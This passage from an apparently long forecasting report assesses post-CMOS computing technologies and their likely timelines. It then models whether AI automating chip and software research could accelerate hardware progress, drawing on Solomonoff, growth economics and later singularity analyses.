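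The earlier successors also had customers outside computing who had paid to make the parts cheap and reliable. Manufacturers made vacuum tubes for radios before anyone built electronic computers, and they sold transistors for hearing aids and radios before computer makers adopted them widely. Nobody buys today's candidates, such as nanotube or spin-based logic, in comparable quantities.

Moravec had better evidence for optimism. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers wrote many articles warning that progress would soon end. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, but progress continued both times. He pointed out that solutions to the 1970s problems had existed in laboratories for years before anyone needed them. But the solutions he lists, such as shorter-wavelength light, better insulators and lower voltages, improved silicon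 chips rather than replacing them. The record is therefore a good reason to doubt predictions that silicon has reached its limits, but a weaker reason to expect another technology to take over.

### How the predicted successors have fared

Moravec and Kurzweil both named candidates, which makes it possible to check them a quarter of a century later.

| Candidate | What they expected | Position in 2026 |
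|---|---|---|
| Single-electron transistors and quantum dots (Moravec) | Over 1,000 times the density, possibly 1,000 times the speed | Not in commercial processors |
| Switches made of single molecules (Moravec) | A billion times more circuitry in a given volume | Laboratory research |
| Carbon nanotubes (Kurzweil) | One cubic inch a million times as powerful as a human brain | Small prototype processors |
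| Three-dimensional silicon chips (Kurzweil) | One of several ways to continue the trend | In mass production, mostly for memory |
| Optical computing (Kurzweil) | Another way to continue it | Light carries data in mass-market products, but does arithmetic only in prototypes |
| Quantum computers (both) | Much faster at some problems | Small machines for research |

Moravec's favourite candidates relied on electrons behaving like waves. In a single-electron transistor or a quantum dot, interference between these waves controls the current. At the scale of 1998 circuits, a little heat disrupted the interference, so the devices mostly worked only within a few degrees of absolute zero. Moravec expected them to work at room temperature once they shrank to about 0.01 micrometres. Manufacturers now make parts of silicon transistors that small, but those transistors still work conventionally.

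Kurzweil correctly predicted that chips would be built in three dimensions. Manufacturers stack memory in many layers and have begun to stack logic. But these chips are made of silicon, which he expected to be reaching its limits, and stacking has produced far smaller gains than he expected from nanotubes.

### Carbon nanotubes

The most direct way to replace CMOS is to keep the transistor and change the material that carries the current. A carbon nanotube is a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon rolled into a tube about a nanometre wide. Electrons pass through it easily, and its thinness gives the transistor's gate good control over the current, so a nanotube transistor should be able to do the same work with less energy.

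Hills, Lau and colleagues built a 16-bit processor entirely from carbon nanotube transistors, more than 14,000 of them (*Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors*, 2019). Depending on the angle at which its carbon sheet is rolled, a nanotube can behave like a metal, so that it conducts all the time and the transistor never turns off. About a third of unsorted nanotubes are metallic. The team designed its circuits to tolerate some of these faults.

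The problem gets harder on larger chips. In 2023, researchers at Peking University made transistors from aligned nanotubes. The tubes were packed about 300 to the micrometre, and 99.9999% of them were semiconducting. A transistor a tenth of a micrometre wide would contain about 30 tubes, so roughly three in 100,000 transistors would include a metallic one. A chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would have about 2.4 million such transistors. The researchers reported that the individual transistors outperformed silicon transistors of the 45 nm generation, but chips of that generation went on sale in 2007.

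Existing factories may be able to make nanotube transistors. According to MIT News, researchers at MIT made them in commercial facilities in 2020 with the equipment used for silicon transistors. MIT News also reports that the researchers cut the time a wafer sits in a nanotube solution from the 48 hours used in the laboratory to 150 seconds by drying the wafer at intervals.

More recent records are for speed. *Terahertz metal–oxide–semiconductor transistors based on aligned carbon nanotube arrays* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes transistors for frequencies hundreds of times higher than the clock speed of a present-day processor. This is useful for radio equipment but less so for forecasting computing, because such figures describe a single transistor, while heat and wiring limit the clock speed of a whole chip.

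Nanotubes might help more by making stacked chips practical. Making silicon transistors takes high temperatures that would damage finished circuits underneath. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing After Carbon Nanotube FETs* reports that nanotube transistors can be made at lower temperatures, so a manufacturer could stack logic and memory with very dense connections between them. Philip Wong of Stanford University told the magazine that nanotubes outperform silicon "if every piece comes together", but for now the pieces work only separately.

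### Two-dimensional materials

Two-dimensional materials such as molybdenum disulfide are naturally only a few atoms thick. Unlike silicon, they still conduct well at that thickness, so they might allow shorter transistors that leak less.

Mingrui Ao and colleagues at Fudan University built the most complex circuit made from two-dimensional semiconductors reported by 2025. *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors* (2025) describes their processor, which has 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors and runs standard 32-bit instructions. Earlier circuits of this kind had at most a few hundred transistors. The team also developed 25 types of logic unit that engineers can use to design other chips.

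Zhang reports in *World's first 1-nanometre RISC-V chip made in China with 2D materials* that the chip was due to enter pilot production and can be made without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique used for the finest details on leading silicon chips. The "1-nanometre" in the headline refers to the thickness of the material and does not mean that the chip rivals a silicon process with a similar name.

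The processor ran at 1 kilohertz, about a million times slower than an ordinary one, and drew 0.43 milliwatts. Even if it completed an instruction in every cycle, each would have taken 0.43 microjoules, around 600,000 times the energy of a 16-bit operation on an H100. The comparison is harsh, since this was a university prototype meant to show that thousands of the transistors could work together, but it does show how much engineering remains. Semiconductor Today (2025) quotes the team as expecting these materials to excel elsewhere, in edge computing (processing data close to where a device collects it) and intelligent sensing.

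### Tunnelling and spin devices

Other proposals change how the switch works. The 60-millivolt limit applies to transistors in which electrons need enough energy to get over a barrier. In a tunnelling transistor, electrons pass through the barrier instead, and the current can change more sharply. The circuit could then run at a lower voltage and use less energy.

Spin devices represent a bit by the direction a tiny magnet points instead of by electric charge. The magnet keeps its state when the power is off, and a single device can do a job that takes several transistors, but magnets are slow to flip.

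Nikonov and Young (2013), in *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking*, compared 13 such proposals with CMOS. The two Intel researchers calculated how large, fast and power-hungry a circuit for adding 32-bit numbers would be if engineers built it from each device. They then limited the power to 10 watts per square centimetre, because a chip has to get rid of its heat:

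**additions under the limit = additions at full speed × the smaller of 1 and (power limit ÷ power at full speed)**

The table gives some of their results. The last two columns are in thousands of trillions of additions per second per square centimetre.

| Device | Time per addition (picoseconds) | Energy per addition (femtojoules) | Additions at full speed | Additions under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
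| High-performance CMOS | 84 | 2.48 | 18.79 | 4.04 |
| Tunnelling transistor, two materials | 138 | 0.59 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| Tunnelling transistor, graphene | 331 | 0.23 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Spin-wave device | 12,084 | 0.26 | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| All-spin logic | 26,261 | 20.78 | 1.84 | 0.48 |

Only the tunnelling transistor made from two materials beat high-performance CMOS, by a factor of 2.1. Nikonov and Young thought it presumptuous to expect accuracy better than a factor of two so early, though they hoped the comparisons between devices would be more reliable than the absolute figures. Their results also depend on optimistic assumptions about materials and on every device working as intended.

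The result also depends on the benchmark's power limit, which is somewhat arbitrary. By the benchmark's formula, CMOS wins whenever the limit is above about 21 watts per square centimetre. Nvidia's B200 draws roughly 60 watts per square centimetre of logic die, but the comparison is loose because that figure includes memory and long wires, which the benchmark leaves out. Still, the tunnelling transistor looks more suitable for a phone than for a well-cooled data centre, unless electricity becomes a much larger part of the cost.

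*Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (Pan and Naeemi, 2017) updated the comparison and found ways to make slow devices more useful. One was to divide each addition into many short stages, so that a circuit can start the next addition before it finishes the previous one. This way, most of the charge-based devices and three spin devices did more computation than high-performance CMOS under the same power limit. The approach should suit AI, which involves huge numbers of independent calculations.

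Pan and Naeemi also tested a type of neural network in which each unit is connected to its neighbours. Spin devices did far better at this than at ordinary arithmetic, because a single magnet can add up its inputs much as a neuron does. However, the test was to recall stored patterns from slightly corrupted inputs, a much simpler task than training a language model. When sending a signal along a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, spin devices fell even further behind than in arithmetic. This is a serious weakness, because wires already account for more than half of a chip's switching power.

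Most of these figures come from simulations and can change a great deal when those simulations are revised. One proposed graphene transistor requires electrons to pair up with holes (the gaps that missing electrons leave) and form a collective state. Nikonov and Young note that the original theory predicted this would happen above room temperature, while later calculations put it far below 1 kelvin. In a more realistic model of another graphene device, the difference between its on and off currents was ten times smaller. But better simulations improved the outlook for several tunnelling transistors.

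Researchers also abandon many candidates. By 2017, Pan and Naeemi had dropped five of the 13 devices that Nikonov and Young had compared, because the devices were uncompetitive or few people were still working on them. At a 2014 workshop, experts voted nanotube, tunnelling and nanowire transistors among the most promising logic devices. Of the three, the nanowire transistor is the only one that can be made of ordinary silicon, and it is the closest to a product today, since it resembles the gate-all-around transistors that manufacturers now make.

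*Beyond CMOS* (2023), a chapter of the chip industry roadmap from the engineering association IEEE, concludes that nobody has identified a device that can compete with the CMOS transistor. It considers any current candidate unlikely to replace CMOS completely and describes special-purpose accelerators that work alongside CMOS as more promising. But it says such an accelerator would probably need to perform ten times better than a CMOS version to be worthwhile.

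### New ways to do arithmetic

An accelerator for AI does not need a better general-purpose switch if it can multiply matrices in some other way. Analogue in-memory computing does this with the memory itself. Each cell stores a number as its conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. When a voltage is applied to the cell, the current equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire:

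**current in column = sum of (voltage on each row × conductance of each cell)**

A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells thus does a million multiplications at once without moving the stored numbers. In 2023, IBM researchers reported a speech-recognition chip with 35 million such cells that did up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. The B200 does about 9 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, so digital chips have nearly caught up on that measure. However, IBM used a much older manufacturing process, and the operations are not equivalent.

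Precision is the main obstacle. Conductances drift and currents are noisy, and the chip has to convert its analogue results back into digital numbers. Each extra bit of precision requires the converter to distinguish twice as many levels, which can quickly use up the energy saved. The approach also suits running a model better than training one, because training constantly changes the stored numbers and many memory cells wear out when rewritten.

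Photonic chips calculate with light. A beam splits and recombines in tiny waveguides, and the chip multiplies by a chosen number by adjusting how much light takes each path. Different colours can pass through the same waveguide at once. In 2025, the company Lightmatter described in *Nature* a photonic processor that did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second and ran standard AI models. It used about 80 watts, including the lasers, so it did 0.8 trillion operations per joule, a little over half of an H100's peak efficiency.

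Light loses little energy inside a photonic chip, but the chip uses energy to convert electrical data into light and back. Optical parts are much larger than transistors and cannot shrink far below the wavelength of the light. Photonics has no equivalent of dense electronic memory, so the data still has to come from conventional chips. It has a better chance of replacing long electrical wires, where light already competes well, than of replacing transistors.

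Thermodynamic computers use random thermal noise, which other chips try to suppress. Their circuits fluctuate between states, and a designer sets how likely each state is, so reading the circuit produces a random sample from a chosen distribution. Image generators and some other AI models need many such samples. In 2025, the company Extropic estimated that its design could match a GPU on a test of generating small pictures of clothing, using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate came from a simulation of a chip that did not yet exist. Developers would also have to redesign their models for the hardware, and the new models might not perform as well as current ones at larger sizes.

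### Ways around the energy limits

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance. Their switch, the Josephson junction, consists of two superconductors separated by a thin barrier, and it can switch within a few trillionths of a second while using very little energy. But the usual versions work only at about 4 kelvin. Removing one watt of heat at that temperature takes at least 70 watts of power, by the laws of thermodynamics:

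**minimum power per watt removed = (300 K − 4.2 K) ÷ 4.2 K ≈ 70**

Real refrigerators use several times the theoretical minimum energy, so a superconducting chip has to be hundreds of times as efficient as silicon before it saves any energy overall. Around 2020, researchers at Yokohama National University built a simple 4-bit processor that they estimated would be about 80 times as efficient as silicon, even with cooling. But it had just over 20,000 junctions, and junctions are much bigger than transistors. Large AI models also need a lot of memory, and nobody has yet made a dense memory that works well at these temperatures.

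Reversible computing recovers the energy that ordinary circuits throw away. A conventional circuit charges a wire abruptly and turns about half of the energy involved into heat. If the voltage instead rises gradually over a time T, the heat is roughly:

**heat ≈ capacitance × voltage² × (resistance × capacitance ÷ T)**

A circuit that takes ten times as long over each step gives off a tenth of the heat, and it can return most of the energy to its supply. To do this throughout a calculation, it has to keep enough information to run each step backwards, which also avoids the Landauer limit on erasing bits. In 2025, the start-up Vaire Computing tested this kind of energy recovery on a chip made with a conventional CMOS process.

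The obstacle is economic, because a circuit that runs ten times more slowly needs ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time. An H100 costs $26,000, plus about $5,000 for power and buildings over four years. Replacing it with ten slower chips at the same price would raise the chip cost to $260,000 and cut the cost of power and buildings to about $500, making the total over eight times higher. Slowing circuits down saves money only when power and buildings cost more than chips. That might happen if chips become very cheap, so reversible computing is more plausible as a late extension of silicon than as an early rival.

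### Quantum computers

Quantum computers belong on a separate list because they do not make ordinary operations cheaper. Their basic unit, the qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. A set of qubits can hold a combination of many possible answers, and the programmer must arrange the steps so that, as Moravec put it, the wanted answers reinforce one another and the rest cancel out. Researchers know how to do this for only some problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules.

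Moravec wrote when the largest quantum computers had three or four qubits. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105. Google showed that spreading each piece of information over more qubits made errors less common, which is essential for long calculations. But useful applications will probably require thousands of qubits or more.

The best general method for searching on a quantum computer reduces N steps to roughly the square root of N, so a search through a trillion possibilities would take about a million steps. The advantage disappears if each step takes a million times as long as a step on an ordinary processor. Neural networks also process enormous amounts of ordinary data, and loading it into a quantum computer takes time. A forecaster can reasonably expect quantum computers to help chemists, perhaps including those who look for new chip materials, but should leave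 these machines out of forecasts of the price of a FLOP.

### Testing a candidate

Announcements of a new device usually compare one part of it with the same part of an existing chip. Seven tests help judge whether buyers of computation would benefit from the gain.

| Test | What a candidate needs to pass |
|---|---|
| Cost per useful operation | A large saving on the whole system, including memory, power and cooling |
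| Precision | The accuracy that current AI models need, throughout training if the forecast is about training |
| Memory and data movement | Enough memory, and fast enough connections to keep the arithmetic busy |
| Yield | A good share of working chips when each has billions of parts |
| Factory compatibility | A process that existing factories can run on existing machines |
| Software | Programs that run without years of rewriting |
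| Time to volume | Pilot production already under way, if the forecast needs it within a decade |

Cost is where impressive claims shrink most. Suppose that a new device makes arithmetic 100 times cheaper, and that arithmetic is 30% of the cost of a system. The other 70% stays the same, so the new cost is:

**0.70 + 0.30 ÷ 100 = 0.703**

The system becomes 1.4 times cheaper, and even free arithmetic would hardly improve on that. To make the whole system ten times cheaper, a technology would have to affect at least 90% of the cost. In-memory computing reduces the cost of data movement as well as arithmetic, which gives it an advantage over a photonic multiplier that relies on conventional memory.

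Yield can also be misleading. The Fudan team reported a manufacturing yield of 99.77% for its two-dimensional technology. If this is the chance that any one part works, faults are independent, and a chip fails if any part does, then only a tenth of chips with 1,000 parts would work. Each further 1,000 parts would reduce that share by another factor of ten. For 60% of chips with 80 billion transistors to work, no more than about six transistors in a trillion could fail. Manufacturers relax this requirement by including spare circuits, but not by enough to make 99.77% sufficient.

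A new device should be compared with the silicon that will be on sale when it reaches the market. If a device is ten times better than today's silicon but takes ten years to reach the market, it will have no advantage left if silicon improves by 26% a year. If silicon improves at the recent rate of 49% a year, the device will be more than five times worse. Silicon's steady improvement has probably kept many good ideas out of the market, and this obstacle would shrink if silicon slowed down.

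Software adds to the delay, because a customer who changes hardware has to adapt programs that developers have spent years writing for Nvidia's chips and a few others. Neural networks have made this easier, since a chip that multiplies matrices accurately can do most of their computation. Thermodynamic computers don't have this advantage because they need different models.

### From laboratory to volume production

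Even technologies that succeed take decades. The table gives rough dates for two that reached volume production in the 2010s, together with CMOS.

| Technology | Early demonstration | Volume production | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS | 1963 | 1980s | About 20 years |
| FinFET | 1989, a similar transistor at Hitachi | 2011, Intel | 22 years |
| EUV lithography | 1986, first images at the Japanese company NTT | About 2019 | 33 years |

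The starting points are debatable. Counting from the late 1990s, when the University of California, Berkeley, developed the modern FinFET, would shorten that delay to about 13 years. But all three succeeded, so their average leaves out the ideas that never reached a factory. They were also easier to adopt than most of the present candidates. FinFETs and EUV lithography both improved silicon chips, and the industry knew it needed them.

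Researchers made the first nanotube transistors in 1998. A delay of 20 to 33 years would put volume production between 2018 and 2031, and most of that period has passed. For transistors made from a single layer of molybdenum disulfide, which date from 2011, the same delay gives 2031 to 2044. IEEE's roadmap suggests the later part of that range, because it lists making nanotubes with consistent properties and two-dimensional materials with few defects among the problems still to solve between 2029 and 2037.

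### Entering a successor in a forecast

A forecaster can include all this with three numbers: the probability p that a successor succeeds, the year it reaches volume production, and how much cheaper it makes a whole system. The chance of reaching the required computation by a given year is then:

**chance = (1 − p) × chance without a successor + p × chance with one**

Averaging the possible gains is a mistake. A 10% chance of a hundredfold improvement differs from a certain tenfold improvement because it leaves the buyer with a 90% chance of no improvement.

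An estimate of the probability that at least one post-CMOS technology succeeds should account for the candidates being likely to fail together, since most of them face the same problems with memory, factories and software. If eight technologies each had an independent 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 34%. Because of the shared problems, the actual chance would be lower.

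The illustrative model with capped spending shows how to use the three numbers. In that model, if software did not improve, developers needed computation to become 3,200 times cheaper after 2029. With improvement of 49% a year, this took until 2049. But silicon would reach its ceiling, a 1,300-fold improvement over 2025, in about 2043, when the price would still be about 12 times too high. The probabilities below are only examples.

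| What happens | Probability | When the price is low enough |
|---|---|---|
| No successor, or one that adds less than 12-fold | 60% | Never |
| A successor that adds at least 12-fold is ready by 2043 | 15% | 2049 |
| A successor that adds at least 12-fold is ready in 2050 | 25% | 2056 |

In the last case, prices stay flat for seven years and then take another six to fall 12-fold. With these probabilities, the chance of reaching the target is 15% by 2049 and 40% by 2056. The size of the gain matters as much as its timing, because a tenfold improvement would leave developers just short of the target whenever it came.

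A successor to CMOS hardly matters for forecast dates before the mid-2030s. No candidate is close to volume production for AI, and a chip factory alone takes four or five years to plan and build. Silicon also has enough room to improve until then. The low end of the estimated range is a further 250-fold improvement, which would last until about 2039 at the recent rate. A forecaster might still allow a 5% chance that a successor makes computation five times cheaper in 2032. The forecast date might move about four years earlier in that scenario, but the overall median would barely change. Forecasts that include rapid software progress often have dates before the mid-2030s, so they depend little on what replaces CMOS.

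Forecasts for the 2040s and later are more likely to depend on a successor to silicon, especially if they rely mainly on hardware. Conventional silicon probably can't deliver Cotra's million-fold fall in price, so the later part of her range assumes a successor without giving it a probability. New devices will struggle to catch up if silicon keeps improving quickly, but if it stalls, chip makers will have more time and a stronger reason to develop them. A forecaster who expects silicon to slow down early should therefore give a successor a higher probability, but shouldn't expect it sooner than its factories and materials allow.

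## Counting AI's own effect on hardware progress

Most forecasters use hardware trends to estimate when the first AI capable of transforming the world will arrive, as in the calculations so far. Others use them to argue that AI will then design better chips, those chips will run more AI, and progress will accelerate into a singularity. That argument depends on falling prices, on how strongly chip technology responds to research, and on whether anything other than research holds it back.

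### The speed-doubling argument

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, credits the argument to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because researchers do two years of work. Once the researchers are AI programs as good as people, they run on the computers they improve. After two years their speed doubles, so they do the next two years' work in one calendar year, and the next in six months:

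**2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years**

The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are, and the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half. Hutter points out that if this is valid, Moore's law implies its own end through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect. He thinks physics probably rules out infinite speed, but that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the result could still come close to a singularity.

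The version that Solomonoff published in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) adds more researchers instead of faster ones. It has two equations:

- dc/dt = R × x. The research community c grows as a budget of R dollars a year buys machines, with x units of computing power per dollar.
- d(ln x)/dt = k × c. Computing power per dollar improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community.

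If the community stayed the same size, x would double every four years. But a growing community improves x faster, which makes the next machines cheaper, and both x and the size of the community reach infinity at a finite date. That date is about 4.6 years away if one year's budget at frozen prices could buy the equivalent of all human computer scientists. It is 11 years away with a tenth of that budget and 21.5 years away with a hundredth.

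Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 forty years later. His forecast was good. At the end of 2025, chips that could do 10¹⁵ operations per second, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not enough to match the brain, cost about $11,000, and even less in 1985 dollars. Solomonoff thought 10,000 such machines would match the world's computer scientists, but in the last quarter of 2025 alone, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips, enough for over five million machines. Hardware alone clearly does not start the process, and Solomonoff had allowed up to 50 years for researchers to find the general theory of problem solving that he thought it needed.

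He also knew that an infinity usually means the equations no longer hold. He thought the weak point was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling. Beyond the next few technologies, he had "only a faith based on performance of the past". Kurzweil's succession of technologies rests on the same faith.

Another problem with Yudkowsky's version is that it needs researchers who think faster. With clock speeds flat, cheaper chips mostly make it possible to run more AI researchers, and doubling their number halves the research time only if they can divide the work. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI takes over research.

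### When growth accelerates

Economists have a more general equation, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. If A is the level of chip technology and E is research effort, then:

**growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)**

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. It equals 1 if twice the effort brings twice the progress, and is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the technology advances. With β = 0.2 and λ = 1, each time a technology becomes twice as good, it needs about 15% more research effort to keep improving at the same rate.

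If AI does the research, and chips that are twice as good supply twice the effort, then E rises in proportion to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the rate falls even though AI is improving the chips it runs on. The speed-doubling argument is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

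Semiconductor history shows that β is not 0. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over roughly four decades, density doubled about 20 times and effort doubled just over four times. Since growth stayed fairly steady, the extra effort must have offset the extra difficulty:

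**λ × 4.2 = β × 20, so β is about 0.2 × λ**

These data show that λ is about five times as large as β, but they don't determine either value, since a λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 fits as well as a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1. The ratio is enough to test the condition.

Bloom's finding, often cited as evidence against a singularity, shows that a constant number of researchers would make slower and slower progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites it for this point. But the same numbers imply acceleration if effort grows as fast as the technology does. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up in calendar time even though each improvement takes more work, as long as the work done per year grows faster still.

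### From human researchers to AI researchers

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) apply this reasoning to AI in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a paper from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. They define r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative research doubles. It corresponds to λ ÷ β, so acceleration requires an r above 1. For computation per dollar they start from an r of about 5, the same as the ratio above, though both figures come from the same decades of human research.

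They then adjust it:

- AI would supply only the thinking, which they assume makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research. This lowers r to about 3.
- Better chips also allow developers to train more capable AI, so the researchers improve as well as multiply. This might double r to about 6.
- The easiest improvements come first, which lowers it to perhaps 4.
- Experts think chips are approaching fundamental limits, which lowers it again by an unstated amount.

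They conclude that r is still well above 1, and estimate about a 65% chance that AI-designed chips alone would sustain accelerating progress. The doubling for capability is the adjustment most open to doubt. Without it, a similar reduction for easy improvements would leave r at about 2, before allowing for physical limits.

The history of human research may also be a poor guide to λ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to treating researchers as interchangeable, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. Cheap chips that run a million copies of a mediocre engineer might therefore add little. Solomonoff instead expected human history to underestimate the gains. In an afterthought to his paper, he argued that a machine n times as large would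 do far more than n times as much science, because its parts could share everything they knew, while human scientists have to communicate in words.

Computers have only ever helped people with the thinking, so the historical record can't show what happens when computers do all of it. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asks how much Intel's engineers would slow down if they had to use computers from 1998. He doesn't know, but thinks it would be badly wrong to expect them to work at the pace of 1998. If he is right, better computers were a fairly small part of the effort that kept Moore's law going.

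The table shows how much λ matters. In every case, the first doubling takes two years, and the AI researchers receive better chips after each doubling.

| λ | β | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Years for ten doublings | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.93 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 20 | Never |
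| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.07 | 28 | Never |

The time needed for ten doublings is more useful than the time to infinity, because conventional silicon has only about ten doublings left. Crossing the threshold changes that time little, making it a few years shorter if λ is slightly above β and a few years longer if λ is slightly below.

### Factories, experiments, money and ceilings

All these calculations assume that a better chip exists as soon as somebody has designed it. Hutter accepts that factories would still have to make each generation. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but that they need about a year to make as many chips as are already in use, and that a new factory takes years to build.

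With a minimum delay, the arithmetic no longer produces a singularity. If no doubling can take less than a year, the series becomes 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. Ten doublings then take 11 years, much less than the 20 they would take at a constant two-year pace, but this is ordinary exponential growth. The minimum could fall, because chip makers already develop several generations at once and AI might find ways to build factories faster. For the original argument to hold, though, the minimum would have to keep halving forever.

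Physical experiments are another source of delay. Davidson and colleagues multiply r by 60%, treating extra thinking as a partial substitute for laboratories and test wafers. This is plausible if AI can simulate a manufacturing process before anyone tries it. If nothing can substitute for experiments, Amdahl's formula applies to research too. If experiments that nobody can shorten take up 40% of the time needed for each improvement, even instantaneous thinking would speed up progress only 2.5-fold (1 ÷ 0.4).

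Effort keeps pace with chip technology only if somebody pays to replace the old chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this as an economic feedback loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which buys more computation, which makes AI more capable. They consider it self-evident that this already happens within single companies. But they warn that power, capital or economic growth could run short, and that political opposition might interfere. They cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

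Physical limits restrict how far AI could accelerate hardware progress. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve by about six orders of magnitude before reaching those limits, and that making more chips could add another five. Conventional silicon probably has room for only about three of those six, and the rest would require post-CMOS hardware, which AI might help to develop. Without such hardware, AI's improvements to chip technology would only bring silicon's last thousandfold gain sooner.

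### Chalmers, Walsh and Thorstad

David Chalmers published the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in 2010. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, note that he distinguished a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last. They also note that in practice the two would reinforce each other. Chalmers argued that people who had built a human-level AI could probably soon improve the method that produced it, and that the better AI could then do the same.

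Hutter lists the obstacles that Chalmers considered in three groups:

- **Structural obstacles:** intelligence may have an upper limit, the process may never take off, returns may diminish, or researchers may get stuck with a design that no small change improves.
- **Manifestation obstacles:** a disaster could interrupt the process, somebody could actively prevent it, or those involved might not want to continue.
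- **Correlation obstacles:** the ability that improves itself may not bring along the other abilities people care about.

Both men thought a lack of inclination was the most likely reason a singularity would not happen, though Hutter did not consider it very likely. The growth equation covers only diminishing returns, through β. A forecaster has to account for the other obstacles separately, so Davidson and colleagues say that their percentages ignore regulation and other human constraints.

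When he wrote *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. He objected to relying on Moore's law because speed does not make a thinker more intelligent. A dog that thinks faster, for example, is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good answer to anyone who infers intelligence from processing power, but the speed-doubling argument starts with AI that already does research as well as people do, and an engineer who thinks twice as fast gets more engineering done.

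Walsh also saw no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. In the growth equation, the tipping point comes when AI can do chip research, because only then does research effort start to rise with the technology. AI need not match human intelligence in general to reach that point.

Another objection, which he considered one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. His example in 2016 was that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself. That evidence is now out of date, because AI has begun to contribute to its own development. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's assessment that its Claude Mythos Preview model made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. However, Anthropic was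 testing its own product, and choosing well among research options is only part of research.

Walsh used the same arithmetic as Yudkowsky to argue for diminishing returns instead. If each generation's improvement is half the size of the last, a system could improve itself forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent. Whether the gains shrink like this or the time between them does is an empirical question. The data on chips have so far supported acceleration, but they come from a period when chip technology was much further from its limits.

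Walsh's argument from computational complexity applies to both chips and software. Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even exponential growth in computing power barely helps. But he admits that much of AI finds good solutions to problems that are too hard to solve exactly. Chip designers do the same when they arrange billions of transistors, and an AI designing chips would only have to find better arrangements than they do.

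The philosopher David Thorstad has also argued that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up the rest, and that physical resources run out. The growth equation and the factory delays already reflect these difficulties. He adds that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. For example, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy found that the ratings of chess programs rose linearly over more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially.

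The chess example depends on the choice of scale, a problem Walsh himself warned about for measures of intelligence in general. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each additional 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8. When ratings rise linearly, the odds of winning therefore grow exponentially. AI's effect on hardware progress depends on how much chip research an AI gets done, which neither ratings nor odds of winning at chess measure.

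### Acceleration through software alone

AI might be able to speed up its own development even without better chips or cheaper computation. If it finds more efficient ways to train and run models, developers can use their existing computers to run more AI systems to do research, or more capable ones, and these could find further improvements. Davidson and colleagues expect this feedback loop to start first, because AI companies can observe and automate their own work, and training a new model takes only about three months.

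The software loop is faster than the one through chips but probably weaker. Estimates of r for software efficiency range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be met), with 1.4 for training image-recognition models. After adjusting for capability and for limited computation, Davidson and colleagues settle on about 1.

| What AI improves | Their view of r | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance with the loops above it |
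|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | |
| Chip technology | Comfortably above 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production, using robots | Well above 1 | 80% | 90% |

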